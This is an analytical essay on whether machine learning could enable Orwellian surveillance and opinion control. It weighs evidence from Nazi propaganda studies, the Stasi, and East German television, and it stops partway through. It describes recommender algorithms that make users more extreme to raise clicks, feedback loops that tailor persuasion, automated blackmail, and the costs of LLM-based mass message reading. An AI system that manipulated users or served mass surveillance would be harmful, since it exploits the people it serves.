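# AI and the control of behaviour and opinion: the 1984 argument and its evidence

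## The claim: from Orwell's novel to machine learning

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It underlies face recognition, the ranking of posts in social media feeds, and chatbots. Over the past decade, a number of researchers have argued that these methods could give a government the means to watch everyone and to shape what people do and think, as the rulers had in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The argument combines claims about cameras, forecasting, persuasion and political power. Some of these could well be true while others are false, so it helps to separate them before looking at any evidence.

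Orwell's novel, published in 1949, is set in Oceania, a one-party state whose Party members live in front of telescreens, which show broadcasts and send picture and sound back to the police. The hero, Winston Smith, secretly reads a forbidden book that explains the reasoning behind the telescreen. Oceania attributes the book to its official enemy, Emmanuel Goldstein. Goldstein argues that past tyrannies were inefficient because they lacked the equipment. Print made public opinion easier to manipulate, film and radio went further, and television that could receive and transmit at once ended private life. The police could then keep every citizen worth watching in view around the clock and within earshot of official propaganda, with all other channels of communication closed. Goldstein concludes that a state could, for the first time, enforce both complete obedience and complete uniformity of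 opinion.

People who borrow this passage tend to leave out its conditions. Uniform opinion depends as much on closing other channels of communication as on the telescreen. The phrase "worth watching" also excludes the proles, who make up about 85 per cent of Oceania's population and mostly have no telescreen. Orwell never supposes that even Party members are watched all the time. Winston doesn't know how often the police tune in to his telescreen, so he behaves as if they always do. Oceania has the equipment to watch every Party member, but it still needs people to do the watching.

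### Dubarle's governing machine and Wiener's answer

A few months before the novel came out, the French philosopher Dominique Dubarle drew a similar picture from mathematics. Dubarle was a Dominican friar who, according to Futuribles' entry on him, had trained in mathematical logic. On 28 December 1948, he reviewed *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*. In that book, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. The review ran under the headline "vers la machine à gouverner" (towards the governing machine), which Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls sensational.

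Dubarle began by observing that some human affairs, including the development of opinion, show statistical regularity. A machine could collect figures on production and the market, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and compute the most probable course of events. Like the predictors that aimed anti-aircraft guns, it would deal only in probabilities. He then drew on game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of players who each choose their best strategy against the others. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game its citizens play. It could beat any of them, without outside violence, by offering a choice between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation".

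Dubarle did not think the machine was close. The volume of information was one obstacle, and the instability of the predictions was a worse one. People react to what happens in the game, so its rules change during play. His example was the American presidential election of 1948, in which the Gallup poll picked the loser. He saw only two ways to make the predictions stable. Either the mass of players stays ignorant, perhaps because a skilled player has found a way to paralyse their consciousness, or the players have enough good will to hand their decisions to a few people.

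Wiener quoted the review at length and answered it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950; the wording here follows the revised edition of 1954). He feared the people who might use the machine, not the machine itself, which he thought far too crude to take control of anybody. One person or a bloc could use such machines to tighten its hold on everyone else, or political leaders could govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had designed them. He thought both sides of the Cold War already had a governing machine in that looser sense, made up of officials and game theory. In his view, the machine's inability to cope with the range of human variety had protected people so far. It could dominate only a society in which the statistical differences between individuals had shrunk to nothing.

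That reassurance is much less convincing now. Dubarle's machine relied on the average psychology of a population, and variety is a defence against such a machine. A modern model uses the differences between people, learning from millions of records how those who resemble a given person in hundreds of small ways have behaved. Dubarle's own objection remains more convincing, because having more data on each person does not stop people from changing their behaviour once they know that a machine is predicting it.

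### The machine-learning version, in four steps

In its present form the claim is a chain of four steps.

1. *Cheap monitoring.* Software does the reading, listening and looking, so that a state can watch a whole population without hiring a population of watchers.
2. *Prediction of individuals.* From the records a model estimates what a particular person believes or is about to do.
3. *Messages tailored by feedback.* A system chooses what each person sees, measures the response, and adjusts the next message accordingly.
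4. *State command of all three.* One government controls the monitoring, the prediction and the delivery of messages, and applies them to the same people.

In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) gives the plainest version of the argument that AI makes monitoring cheap. He distinguishes surveillance from spying with the example of a private detective. A detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy reports what was said in their conversations. Computers made surveillance cheap long ago, because phones and bank cards record such details as a by-product, but spying stayed expensive because somebody had to listen. Governments could search for forbidden words, but Schneier calls that method coarse and easy to bypass. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns to read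 and write language from large amounts of text. It can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic and report who is talking about what, without the human listener whom Orwell's police still needed. Schneier's argument is about cost, and it leaves open whether the summaries are accurate enough to act on and what a state does with them.

Barez, Friend and colleagues approach the claim from within the machine-learning community in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a 2025 preprint. They identify the politically important features of these systems: real-time processing of enormous amounts of data, decisions without a human in the loop, prediction, and opacity, since outsiders cannot see why a model gave a particular answer. They also distinguish between gathering information about citizens, which lets a state pick out individuals who might do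 something the authorities want to prevent, and controlling the flow of information to citizens. Picking out individuals requires only cheap monitoring and prediction, so a government can get a long way towards Orwell's obedience without persuading anybody. Barez, Friend and colleagues take no position on whether machine learning is a central cause of the recent turn to authoritarian politics in many countries, and make only the more defensible claim that it can strengthen such politics.

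### The feedback loop

The third step introduces persuasion, and its best-known statement comes from François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and the main author of Keras, a machine-learning library. He published a series of tweets in March 2018, in the days after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook data. VentureBeat reported that he thought the privacy breach was a smaller problem than the prospect that a single company's algorithms would soon have both a "complete view" of what people do and believe and "complete control" of the information they take in.

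Each power is familiar on its own. A census office observes people without showing them anything, and a state broadcaster shows everyone the same thing but learns little about how each person reacted. A system that combines the two can estimate a person's present state of mind from what they read, write and click. It predicts how they would react to each item it could show next, and shows the one most likely to move them towards a target. It then observes the response, corrects its estimate and repeats. Engineers call this a control loop (a thermostat is the simplest example), and when the system learns by trial and error which actions bring it nearer to its goal, they call it reinforcement learning. The system does not need to understand the person, and Chollet himself stressed that, in his view, the danger does not depend on very advanced AI.

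How far the loop could change someone's opinions depends on whether its effects last. Suppose that each message shifts a person by half a point on a 100-point scale of support for the government. If every shift stays, forty messages add up to 20 points, which is a conversion. If half of the accumulated shift wears off before the next message arrives, the total never gets past one point, however long the campaign runs. Chollet called the human mind a "static, vulnerable system", and much of his argument depends on its being static. Dubarle had said nearly the opposite seventy years earlier, that the players change as the game goes on. People who discover that a feed is steering them may discount it, or leave. Chollet also worked at Google and was writing about Facebook, and VentureBeat reminded its readers that both companies run such feeds and compete for the same researchers. Because Facebook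 is a company, even a complete loop under its control would not amount to the fourth step.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, describes two versions of the loop, one intended and one unintended. In the unintended version, a social media company tells an algorithm to maximise the probability that users click on what they see. The algorithm can do this by showing people what they like, but Russell argues that it does better by changing people so that they are easier to predict. He thinks users with more extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm makes users more extreme even though no one at the company wants that. He attributes the resurgence of fascism, among other things, to this mechanism. His argument shows that such an algorithm would score higher by changing people if it could,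 but he doesn't give the measurements needed to show that this has happened.

The intended version is closer to Orwell. A system that tracks someone's reading habits can write messages for that person alone and reduce the risk that they disbelieve them. It records whether the person opened the message, how long they spent on it and whether they followed the links, and it uses those signals to score its performance. Advertisers and propagandists have always tried to change minds by changing what people read, but immediate feedback from each reader is new. These signals measure attention, though, and a person may read every word of an article because it infuriates them. A system trained on reading time gets better at holding readers, but click data can't show whether it also gets better at convincing them.

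### Obedience, belief and distraction

Russell also describes ways to control people's behaviour without changing their beliefs. One is automated blackmail, in which a system monitors someone for misconduct and threatens to reveal it unless they pay or obey. In another, a government measures behaviour and rewards or punishes it, treating citizens as learning algorithms to train. Russell thinks the second would fail even by its own standards. He cites Goodhart's law, the rule that people who know their score depends on a measure will work on the measure. Citizens would perfect the outward behaviour that earns points, and visiting a sick friend would come to have no more moral significance than stopping at a red light.

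Compliance is doing what the state wants, whatever one believes. Opinion change is a shift in the belief or preference itself. Goldstein's passage joins them with an "and", but a state can have one without the other. In Orwell's plot, the telescreen makes Winston, who arranges his face before he turns towards it, comply for years while he hates the Party. It takes arrest and torture to change his mind. Schneier argued in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) that people under real surveillance conform and censor themselves when they know someone is always watching. Lawyers and social scientists call this a chilling effect, and it is a finding about behaviour. When people go further and publicly profess a view they do not hold, because their true one is dangerous, the economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification.

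The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. Chollet gives the example of a platform that wants a user to give up an opinion and therefore shows the user's post to people who will attack it. The user thinks twice before posting again, which is a chilling effect, but may still hold the opinion. But compliance may be all a regime needs. If everyone keeps quiet, each person who disagrees has good reason to think they are alone, and they do not organise. Some writers go further and argue that a state with these tools could last indefinitely.

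Aldous Huxley thought this picture left out the more likely danger, which was distraction. In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), a set of essays on his 1932 novel, he complained that the early advocates of a free press had worried only about whether propaganda was true or false. They had overlooked material that was neither, most of it irrelevant, and "man's almost infinite appetite for distractions". Imperial Rome had kept its people good-humoured with poetical dramas and gladiators, he wrote, but it had nothing to match the non-stop supply from newspapers, radio, television and cinema. A government that rules by distraction does not have to frighten or convince its citizens, as long as they are not paying attention. Orwell's novel includes this method too. Hardly anyone watches the proles, who get films, football, beer and gambling.

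Writers now often assign Orwell to China and Huxley to the West. Yaziji (2025), a professor of strategy at the business school IMD, does so too, though he concedes that the contrast is an oversimplification and expects the two models to merge into one in which people are both watched and entertained. This seems a reasonable description of what rulers and companies might want, but it is much harder to test than the four steps, since a person who ignores politics in favour of short videos might have ignored politics anyway. Distraction also adds a third possible outcome to obedience and agreement, which is that a citizen may stop following events. A study that measures only agreement will miss this.

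### What would count as evidence

An invented example shows how researchers measure such effects. Suppose a government wants to know whether a short video raises support for a night curfew. It randomly splits 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. At the start, 40 per cent of each group support the curfew. One group watches the video, and the other, the control group, watches something about gardening. A week later, support is 47 per cent in the first group and 43 per cent in the control group.

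The effect of the video is the difference between the groups, 47 minus 43, or 4 percentage points (pp). An official who reported the full rise of seven would overstate it, because the control group rose by three without the video, perhaps because of a burglary in the news. The effect can also be described as a 9 per cent increase, since 4 is about 9 per cent of 43. Both figures are correct, but the larger one appears more often in headlines. With 1,000 people in each group, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 pp either way, so the true effect could be zero. With 5,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 1.9 pp, and zero is no longer plausible. The effect on the whole country also depends on exposure, meaning whether people receive the message at all. If only one citizen in ten watches the video, an effect of 4 pp on viewers raises the national figure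 by 0.4 pp.

Researchers who study a dictatorship can seldom assign people or towns to groups at random, so they look for a natural experiment, in which geography, timing or weather separates the groups by accident. If the government broadcasts a curfew message by radio and a hill blocks the signal to some towns, those towns can serve as the control group. This works only to the extent that the towns are otherwise alike. If the government put its transmitter where its supporters already lived, the comparison will reflect that existing support as well as any effect of the message.

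Neither design can distinguish compliance from opinion change. The extra 4 people in every 100 may have changed their minds, or they may have taken the video as a hint about what the authorities wanted to hear. To separate the two, a researcher needs answers that nobody can trace to the respondent, or behaviour that people believe is private.

The useful evidence on whether automation makes monitoring take less labour is how many people one officer can follow before and after it, and whether officers act on what the software gives them. Camera counts are weak evidence for this because they measure purchases. This step in the argument would be weaker if more and more alerts went unread, if agencies failed to link their databases, or if people moved their conversations to channels that aren't monitored.

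When a model predicts rare behaviour, most of its alerts can be false even if its error rate is low. In a city of a million people where 1,000 are planning a protest, a model that identifies 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 planners and 9,990 other people, so about one alert in twelve would be right. To support this step of the argument, a forecast would have to be recorded in advance, checked against what people went on to do, and more accurate than simple guesses from age or past arrests. Arrests that follow from the forecast cannot serve as the check, because once the police detain someone, no one can observe what that person would have done. An inaccurate model may still suit a government that wants only compliance, since arbitrary arrests also frighten people.

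Testing whether tailoring works requires a more specific comparison than most persuasion experiments make. If a tailored message works better than no message, that shows only that messages persuade. To show that tailoring adds to the effect, the tailored message has to work better than the best single message sent to everyone, and the difference should still be there weeks later. If the difference disappears, a state could get most of what the loop offers by broadcasting one good message.

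Political scientists and investigative reporters are better placed than experimenters to study state command. Evidence for it would be a single authority that holds citizens' records, runs the forecasts about them and decides what they read, while few other sources are open to them. Evidence against it would include rival agencies that hoard their data, courts that block access, private firms that own the feeds, and easy access to foreign news. The fourth step may also interfere with the third, because the loop learns from honest reactions, and people who know that the state reads their clicks have good reason to click on what it would like to see.

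## Nazi radio and schooling: how far totalitarian propaganda changed opinion

From 1933, the Nazi party ran Germany's radio stations, schools and youth organisations, and used them all to spread the same beliefs. It had no machine that learned from each listener's reactions, so the regime is a test of how far a state could change opinion with broadcasting and teaching alone. Orwell's Goldstein assumed that radio had made opinion easier to manipulate, as did many people who watched Hitler's rise, including the refugee scholar Paul Lazarsfeld. Selb and Munzert (2018) recount in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* that Lazarsfeld looked for the same power in an Ohio county during the American presidential campaign of 1940, and found that the campaign mostly activated views that voters already held. For decades afterwards, researchers seldom measured how far propaganda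 had changed opinion in Nazi Germany.

### The same transmitters, before and after January 1933

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places by the strength of the radio signal that reached them, which they predicted from how a signal fades as it travels from the transmitter. Comparing households with and without a radio would reveal little about the effect of the broadcasts, because people who bought a set probably differed from their neighbours in income and interests. The natural experiment is imperfect because radio stations mostly served cities and the Nazis did better in the countryside. In a crude comparison, the gap between town and country would therefore look like an effect of radio.

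The study is convincing because the content of the broadcasts changed while the transmitters stayed where they were. Under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, the government introduced political news that favoured its own side, and the Nazi vote then grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party took over the airwaves. Adena and colleagues find that by the election of 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete, radio was helping the Nazis. Some other difference between areas with good and poor reception is an unlikely explanation, because its effect would also have had to reverse within five weeks.

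During those five weeks, the new government was also arresting opponents, and its supporters were attacking them in the street. Selb and Munzert describe the March election as only halfway competitive. If the terror was worse in the places that radio reached best, some of the apparent effect of the broadcasts was due to the terror. The finding for the elections before 1933 is more reliable because those elections were free, but it shows the effect of a democratic government using radio against the Nazis.

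Adena and colleagues also studied radio's effects under the dictatorship. Radio helped the party enrol new members while the party consolidated its power. Later, antisemitic broadcasts led to more attacks on Jews and more denunciations of Jews to the authorities by ordinary citizens.

### Hitler's rallies

Before 1933 the Nazis had to rely mainly on mass meetings to reach voters. Selb and Munzert counted 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and March 1933, and estimated the total attendance at 4.5 million or more. Over the same years his party's share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent to more than 37 per cent, but the timing alone doesn't show that the speeches caused the rise.

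Hitler's staff chose where he spoke, though, presumably picking places where they expected to gain. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each area was to get a visit, using factors such as the size of its electorate, the party's local strength and, for 1932, the distance to the nearest airfield. They matched each visited area with unvisited ones that had been about as likely to get a visit, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in each from one election to the next. They excluded neighbouring areas, because people there could have travelled to the rally. The vote rose about as much where Hitler had not spoken, so the speeches made almost no difference.

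The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, which followed an unusually short campaign. Hitler's opponent, the elderly President Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. According to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*, rallies raised Hitler's vote share by one to two percentage points in the areas where he held them. This comparison can detect only the local effect of a visit, so it would miss any effect that newspaper coverage of the speeches had equally across the country.

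### Persuasion in one place, backlash in another

The most important finding about radio is that its effect depended on the audience. Adena and colleagues report that antisemitic broadcasts were most effective in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, the broadcasts made people less likely to act against Jews than they would have been without radio.

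This matters for every other study of persuasion, as an invented example shows. Suppose a broadcast raises support for a policy by 6 points in one district and lowers it by 4 in another of equal size. The average effect is a gain of 1 point, which hides the larger changes in both districts, so a researcher who reported only the average might conclude that the broadcast hardly worked. If the government switched off the transmitter in the second district, the average gain would rise to 3 points with no change to the message.

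It is harder to establish why a broadcast would backfire. Listeners who found it repellent may have come to distrust the regime, or may have noticed for the first time what their government intended for their neighbours. The data describe districts, so they don't show which people changed. Selb and Munzert warn more generally that a shift across a whole area need not mean that the people who heard the message changed their minds. A few local opinion leaders may have gone on to persuade others, or opponents may have been too frightened to vote.

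Sorting districts in this way also requires a record of what people thought before the propaganda began. Election results from the German Empire are one such record, since parties with an exclusively antisemitic programme stood for parliament from the 1890s. The pogroms of the fourteenth century are a much older but less direct one. In *Hatred transformed*, Voigtländer and Voth recall their earlier finding that towns which attacked their Jews at the time of the Black Death were still more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s and 1930s. Other economic historians have argued that this finding is statistically fragile, and Voigtländer and Voth have defended it.

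### What schooling left behind

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the same two economists, Voigtländer and Voth, used those votes to study children. They also used ALLBUS, the German general social survey, which in 1996 and 2006 asked a representative sample seven questions about Jews, each answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They kept only respondents who had German parents and grandparents and had given usable answers, about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They called someone a committed antisemite if they answered 6 or 7, the most hostile end, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for gain. About 4 per cent of the sample met this definition.

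The Nazis worked hard to indoctrinate the young. Racial ideology took up 45 of the 105 pages in the official handbook for training the Hitler Youth, which children had to join. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Taught to hate*, quote a school arithmetic exercise in which pupils had to work out the percentage of "aliens" using the number of Jews in Germany.

Close to 10 per cent of Germans born in the 1930s were committed antisemites when surveyed some sixty years later, against around 3 per cent of those born after 1950. The threefold ratio overstates the effect of Nazi rule, because antisemitism was falling from one generation to the next anyway. After adjusting for education, sex and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, of whom 3.6 per cent were. The difference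 falls to 3.9 points when they compare this group only with other Germans born before 1950. Old age alone can't explain the difference, because people born in the 1910s were older and less antisemitic.

Average opinion also shifted, by 0.35 of a point from 3.15 on the seven-point scale. Both figures are large for an influence that ended half a century earlier, but they fall well short of the uniform opinion that Goldstein described. Roughly nine in ten of the children who grew up under the Nazis' intensive racial teaching either never became committed antisemites by this definition or had since stopped being so.

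The generation born in the 1920s spent longer in Nazi schools than the 1930s generation, but its average views were only as hostile. Its women included more committed antisemites than usual, but its men did not. Voigtländer and Voth think that the most fanatical young men died. Many volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the combat branch of the SS, which had very high casualties. In towns that had been especially active against Jews, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the survey. The explanation fits the data, but the evidence is indirect because the men it concerns did not live to be surveyed.

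As with radio, the effect of schooling depended on what people around the child already believed. In places where antisemitic parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, including places where they put up no candidate, growing up under the Nazis added about 4.3 percentage points to the share of committed antisemites. In a town where those parties had averaged 10 per cent of the vote, the estimates of Voigtländer and Voth imply that it added about 8.3 points. Even in tolerant towns, there is no sign that schooling caused the backlash that radio produced, perhaps because a child of eight has fewer settled views to defend than an adult listener.

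### Repetition, schooling and monopoly

Germans were exposed to several kinds of Nazi propaganda at once, so the effect of each has to be inferred. Voigtländer and Voth tried to separate them by counting radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members per head in each town. If broadcasts, films or activists had deepened children's hatred of Jews, towns with more of them should have produced more antisemites in the 1930s generation. They did not, and the estimated effects were close to zero with narrow margins of error. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling was probably the most effective channel.

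Voigtländer and Voth reach that conclusion by elimination. Every German child went to a Nazi school, so there are no towns without one to use as a comparison. The study also cannot separate the effect of schooling from that of the Hitler Youth, or either from the effect of growing up amid war and defeat. The youngest members of the cohort were six in 1945 and had barely started school. Voigtländer and Voth answer that children show prejudice against outsiders before school age, and they cite memoirs of indoctrination at five and six. This is a fair reply, but it supports an effect of early childhood under the regime as a whole more than an effect of lessons.

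The evidence for the effect of repetition is the weakest. None of these studies varies how often the same person heard the same message. The closest test compared towns with more and fewer radios and cinemas, and found that the extra exposure had no detectable effect on children beyond that of the propaganda they already received.

There is better evidence that propaganda depends on a monopoly over the message. Nazi propaganda added little to the party's vote while rivals could answer it. The two exceptions, the runoff of 1932 and the radio campaign of early 1933, came when the other side was silent or off the air. Even the dictatorship's monopoly was incomplete. In a thesis on Nazi wartime propaganda, Kirwin describes a public that came to depend on rumour, foreign radio stations and the stories of soldiers back from the front.

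### Fear as a rival explanation

Some of the votes, denunciations and survey answers in these studies may show compliance under fear or social pressure rather than a change of opinion. A voter in March 1933 might have backed the Nazis because they looked certain to win. Someone might have denounced another person because of a grudge or to seem loyal.

Evidence from the Soviet Union strengthens this objection. Gehlbach, in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union*, presents a working paper by Sultan Mehmood, Yaroslav Prokhorskoy and the same Hans-Joachim Voth. They find that a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength, roughly the typical gap between a county and the average, was associated with about 40 per cent more arrests. If radio brings repression, people who live near a transmitter may behave differently out of fear.

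Adena and colleagues' results give two partial answers, though neither shows what any denouncer believed. First, the denouncers were ordinary citizens, and nobody had ordered them to write to the police. Second, fear of the regime should push every district the same way, so it does not explain why antisemitic broadcasts reduced hostile acts in districts with little history of antisemitism.

The survey evidence is stronger. Voigtländer and Voth accept that propaganda had some effect while the regime was in power, and ask whether that effect lasted in people who then lived for decades in a democracy. By 1996 the state no longer rewarded antisemitism and it was socially unacceptable, so respondents would have had reason to hide such views, and the survey probably understates them. Although people born in the 1930s may have been no more hostile than their elders and only less embarrassed to say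 so, the survey comes closer to measuring belief than the other measures here.

### What this implies for a persuader who can adapt

Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, held that propaganda works only when it broadly agrees with what its audience already thinks. Voth drew much the same lesson from his own data, telling the *Jerusalem Post* that indoctrination has to be compatible with something people already believe (Sokol 2015). A broadcaster can apply this rule only roughly. *War of the Waves*, a study of the BBC's wartime service to fascist Italy, describes how the BBC tried to do so by concentrating on people already inclined to resist, sending coded instructions to the partisans, and giving everyone else news and counterpropaganda.

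A system that could estimate each listener's prior views could target propaganda far more precisely, sending the antisemitic message only to people likely to welcome it. This would remove the backlash that held down the effect of Nazi radio, so the average effects measured in Germany may understate what the same propaganda could have done with better targeting. But such targeting strengthens beliefs where they already exist. Nazi schooling widened the gap between hostile and tolerant towns, which would be a poor result for a state that wanted every citizen to think alike.

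To make opinion uniform, a propagandist would need a different message that persuades the people the first one repels. Evidence from Nazi Germany can't test this, because everyone in range of a transmitter heard the same broadcast. Experiments with chatbots that adapt to the listener come closer, but none of the subjects grew up using one.

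## The Stasi and the cost of watching a population

The evidence from Nazi Germany is mostly about messages. The best-documented case of surveillance is the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the state that the Soviet Union set up in eastern Germany after the war. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, tried to watch a whole society before software could read or listen, so nearly everything in its files began with a person who had seen, heard or read something. Protesters began to occupy its offices on 4 December 1989, less than a month after the Berlin Wall opened, and saved much of the archive, so historians can estimate how many people the work took.

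### Staff, informers and methods

The GDR founded the Stasi in February 1950 and expanded it sharply after June 1953, when strikes and demonstrations surprised the regime. The BStU, the German agency that took over the Stasi's files, puts its size in 1988 at 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers. In a country of 16 million, that is one employee for about every 176 inhabitants and one informer for about every 85. The employees included a regiment that guarded government buildings, so not all of them did surveillance.

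The figure for informers is less certain than the one for staff. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) attributes it to the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, whose count replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives a lower figure for the 1980s, 142,000, or 0.84 per cent of the population. The Stasi sorted its helpers into several categories, from active spies to people who only provided logistics, which may account for part of the gap.

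Informers were ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and friends and regularly met a Stasi officer in secret. The officer chose them and generally turned volunteers away. Some agreed out of conviction and others for advantages at work, and the Stasi very rarely forced anyone. They were useful because they already belonged to the circle the Stasi wanted to know about.

Officers also inspected the mail, listened in on critics of the regime and secretly broke into their flats. How closely the Stasi watched people depended a good deal on where they lived. Lichter and colleagues mention that the Stasi tapped two million telephone conversations, 17 per cent of them in the district of Magdeburg, which had 8 per cent of the population. About a third of the citizens under constant observation lived in the district of Karl-Marx-Stadt, which had 11 per cent of the population.

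The Stasi preferred quiet methods to arrests and trials. Its officers called one of them *Zersetzung*, roughly "decomposition". They spread stories about a target, with just enough truth to be credible, until friends and colleagues no longer trusted the person. Universities turned away students the Stasi suspected, employers withheld promotions or dismissed people, and a critic's relatives often got into trouble too. A victim might never learn that an officer had planned any of it. The method required detailed private information, which informers supplied, and a good deal of an officer's time.

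### What the reading would cost now

An invented example shows roughly how far software could replace this labour. Suppose a state today has the GDR's 16 million inhabitants, and each sends 40 written messages a day, averaging 15 words. All the figures in this example, including the prices, are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

The population then writes 9.6 billion words a day. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 14,400 words an hour, so reading one day's output once takes about 667,000 hours. That would take 83,000 people reading eight hours a day, every day of the year, with no time to write anything down. If each of them works five days a week, the state needs about 117,000 readers, which is more than the Stasi's full-time staff.

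Companies that sell access to large language models usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. At four tokens for every three words, each person's 600 words come to 800 tokens. Another 200 per person should cover the instructions to the model and its short verdict, which brings the total to 16 billion tokens a day. At $1 per million tokens, the day's reading would cost $16,000. The human readers, paid $20 an hour, would cost $13.3 million, more than 800 times as much.

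Prices vary widely between models and change often, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. At $100 per million tokens, the model would still cost about an eighth as much as human readers. Human readers would be cheaper only if the price rose above about $830.

The calculation covers only reading. Suppose the model wrongly flags one person in a thousand each day. That produces 16,000 false alarms a day, and if an officer needs two hours to dismiss each one, the work will occupy 4,000 officers full-time every day. Officers would also have to investigate the correct alarms, and then question, arrest or discredit people, much as the Stasi did.

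The state would also have to obtain the messages. The GDR ran its own post and telephones, whereas many messages now travel encrypted through foreign companies' services. People who know that software reads their messages can write in code or wait until they meet, and a program that reads text would miss a conversation that an informer in the room would hear.

The comparison also overstates the machine's advantage, because the Stasi never tried to read everything. It picked its targets and read their letters, so most of the saving is on work that no secret police ever attempted. A state no longer has to decide in advance whom to watch. It can keep everyone's messages and search them later, when it becomes interested in someone.

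### What the informers left behind

The Stasi's informers also affected people they never reported on, since nobody could be sure who the informers were. Lichter and colleagues tried to measure how this changed people's behaviour after the GDR ended. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented.

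Their solution relies on a difference between East Germany's district governments and the Stasi's district offices. The districts, created in 1952, had no power to make laws and carried out orders from Berlin. The Stasi's district offices, however, decided for themselves how to secure their territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border therefore had the same laws but were covered by different Stasi offices.

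Lichter and colleagues compared such pairs of counties. A county might still have had many informers for local reasons, so they used only the number predicted by the average in the rest of its district. They took their outcomes from a household survey that has covered East Germans since June 1990, and assigned each person to the county where he or she lived before the Wall fell.

The informers who did the actual spying made up 0.38 per cent of the population in the average county. One standard deviation was 0.14 percentage points, or 14 more informers for every 10,000 inhabitants. An increase of this size had the following effects, according to Lichter and colleagues:

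| Outcome | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 of a standard deviation lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 of a standard deviation lower |
| Monthly income | 84 euros lower, or between 5 and 6 per cent |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |

The survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, and voting in 2005 and 2009, so these effects outlasted the Stasi by well over a decade. They were weaker among people born in 1974 or later, who had spent only part of their childhood in the GDR. Turnout was already lower in heavily watched counties in the 1990 elections, two years before citizens could ask to see their own files, so the effect can't be just a reaction to what the files revealed. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch reached the same conclusions about trust, income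 and unemployment in the peer-reviewed version (2021).

These are large effects for a small difference in the number of informers, and they depend heavily on the study's design. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers were slightly more trusting than others. They were less trusting only when neighbouring counties were compared. Lichter and colleagues suggest that the Stasi put more informers where civic life was stronger, which would hide the damage in a simple comparison. That is plausible, but the difference in the share of informers was only modestly larger between neighbouring counties in different districts (0.149 percentage points) than between neighbours in the same district (0.121 points).

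*Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) used the same household survey and a similar border comparison, but found no link between the number of informers and either trust or education. This conflicts with Lichter and colleagues on trust and also on education, which they consider a main reason for the lower incomes. The 2022 paper restricted its sample to heads of household and used somewhat different controls, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, the effect on trust is only a possibility, though a well-argued one.

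D'Acunto and colleagues found that people from heavily watched counties still conformed more decades later. They were less likely to say they were gay and more likely to support mainstream parties. They were also less likely to go to church, which the communist state had condemned, but no less likely to hold religious beliefs. In this case, surveillance seems to have changed people's behaviour but not their beliefs.

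Other results look more like changes of opinion. People from heavily watched counties worried more about immigration and the eastward enlargement of the European Union. The enlargement happened fourteen years after the GDR ended, so the GDR could hardly have taught them to oppose it. These worries probably reflect a general caution about anything new.

### Western television and a quieter population

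Unlike Orwell's Oceania, the GDR did not block the most popular source of outside information, West German television. Its broadcasts reached most of the country, and by the 1980s between 85 and 90 per cent of East Germans watched them regularly. Many political scientists later assumed that they had helped to bring down the regime.

Kern and Hainmueller tested this with a natural experiment in *Opium for the Masses* (2009). Hills and distance kept the West German television signal from reaching most of the Dresden district, in the south-east. In a survey from the winter of 1988–89, 64 per cent of respondents in the district never watched it, compared with 2 per cent in seven other districts. Dresden was otherwise much like those districts in its living conditions and in how it had voted in 1946, before television arrived. East Germans also seldom moved house, so few people can have left Dresden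 for better reception.

The GDR's own Central Institute for Youth Research conducted the survey of 3,564 people, most of them teenagers and young adults. Its staff handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn. Some respondents may still have hidden their views, but Kern and Hainmueller point out that this would distort their comparison only if people in Dresden did so more, or less, than people elsewhere.

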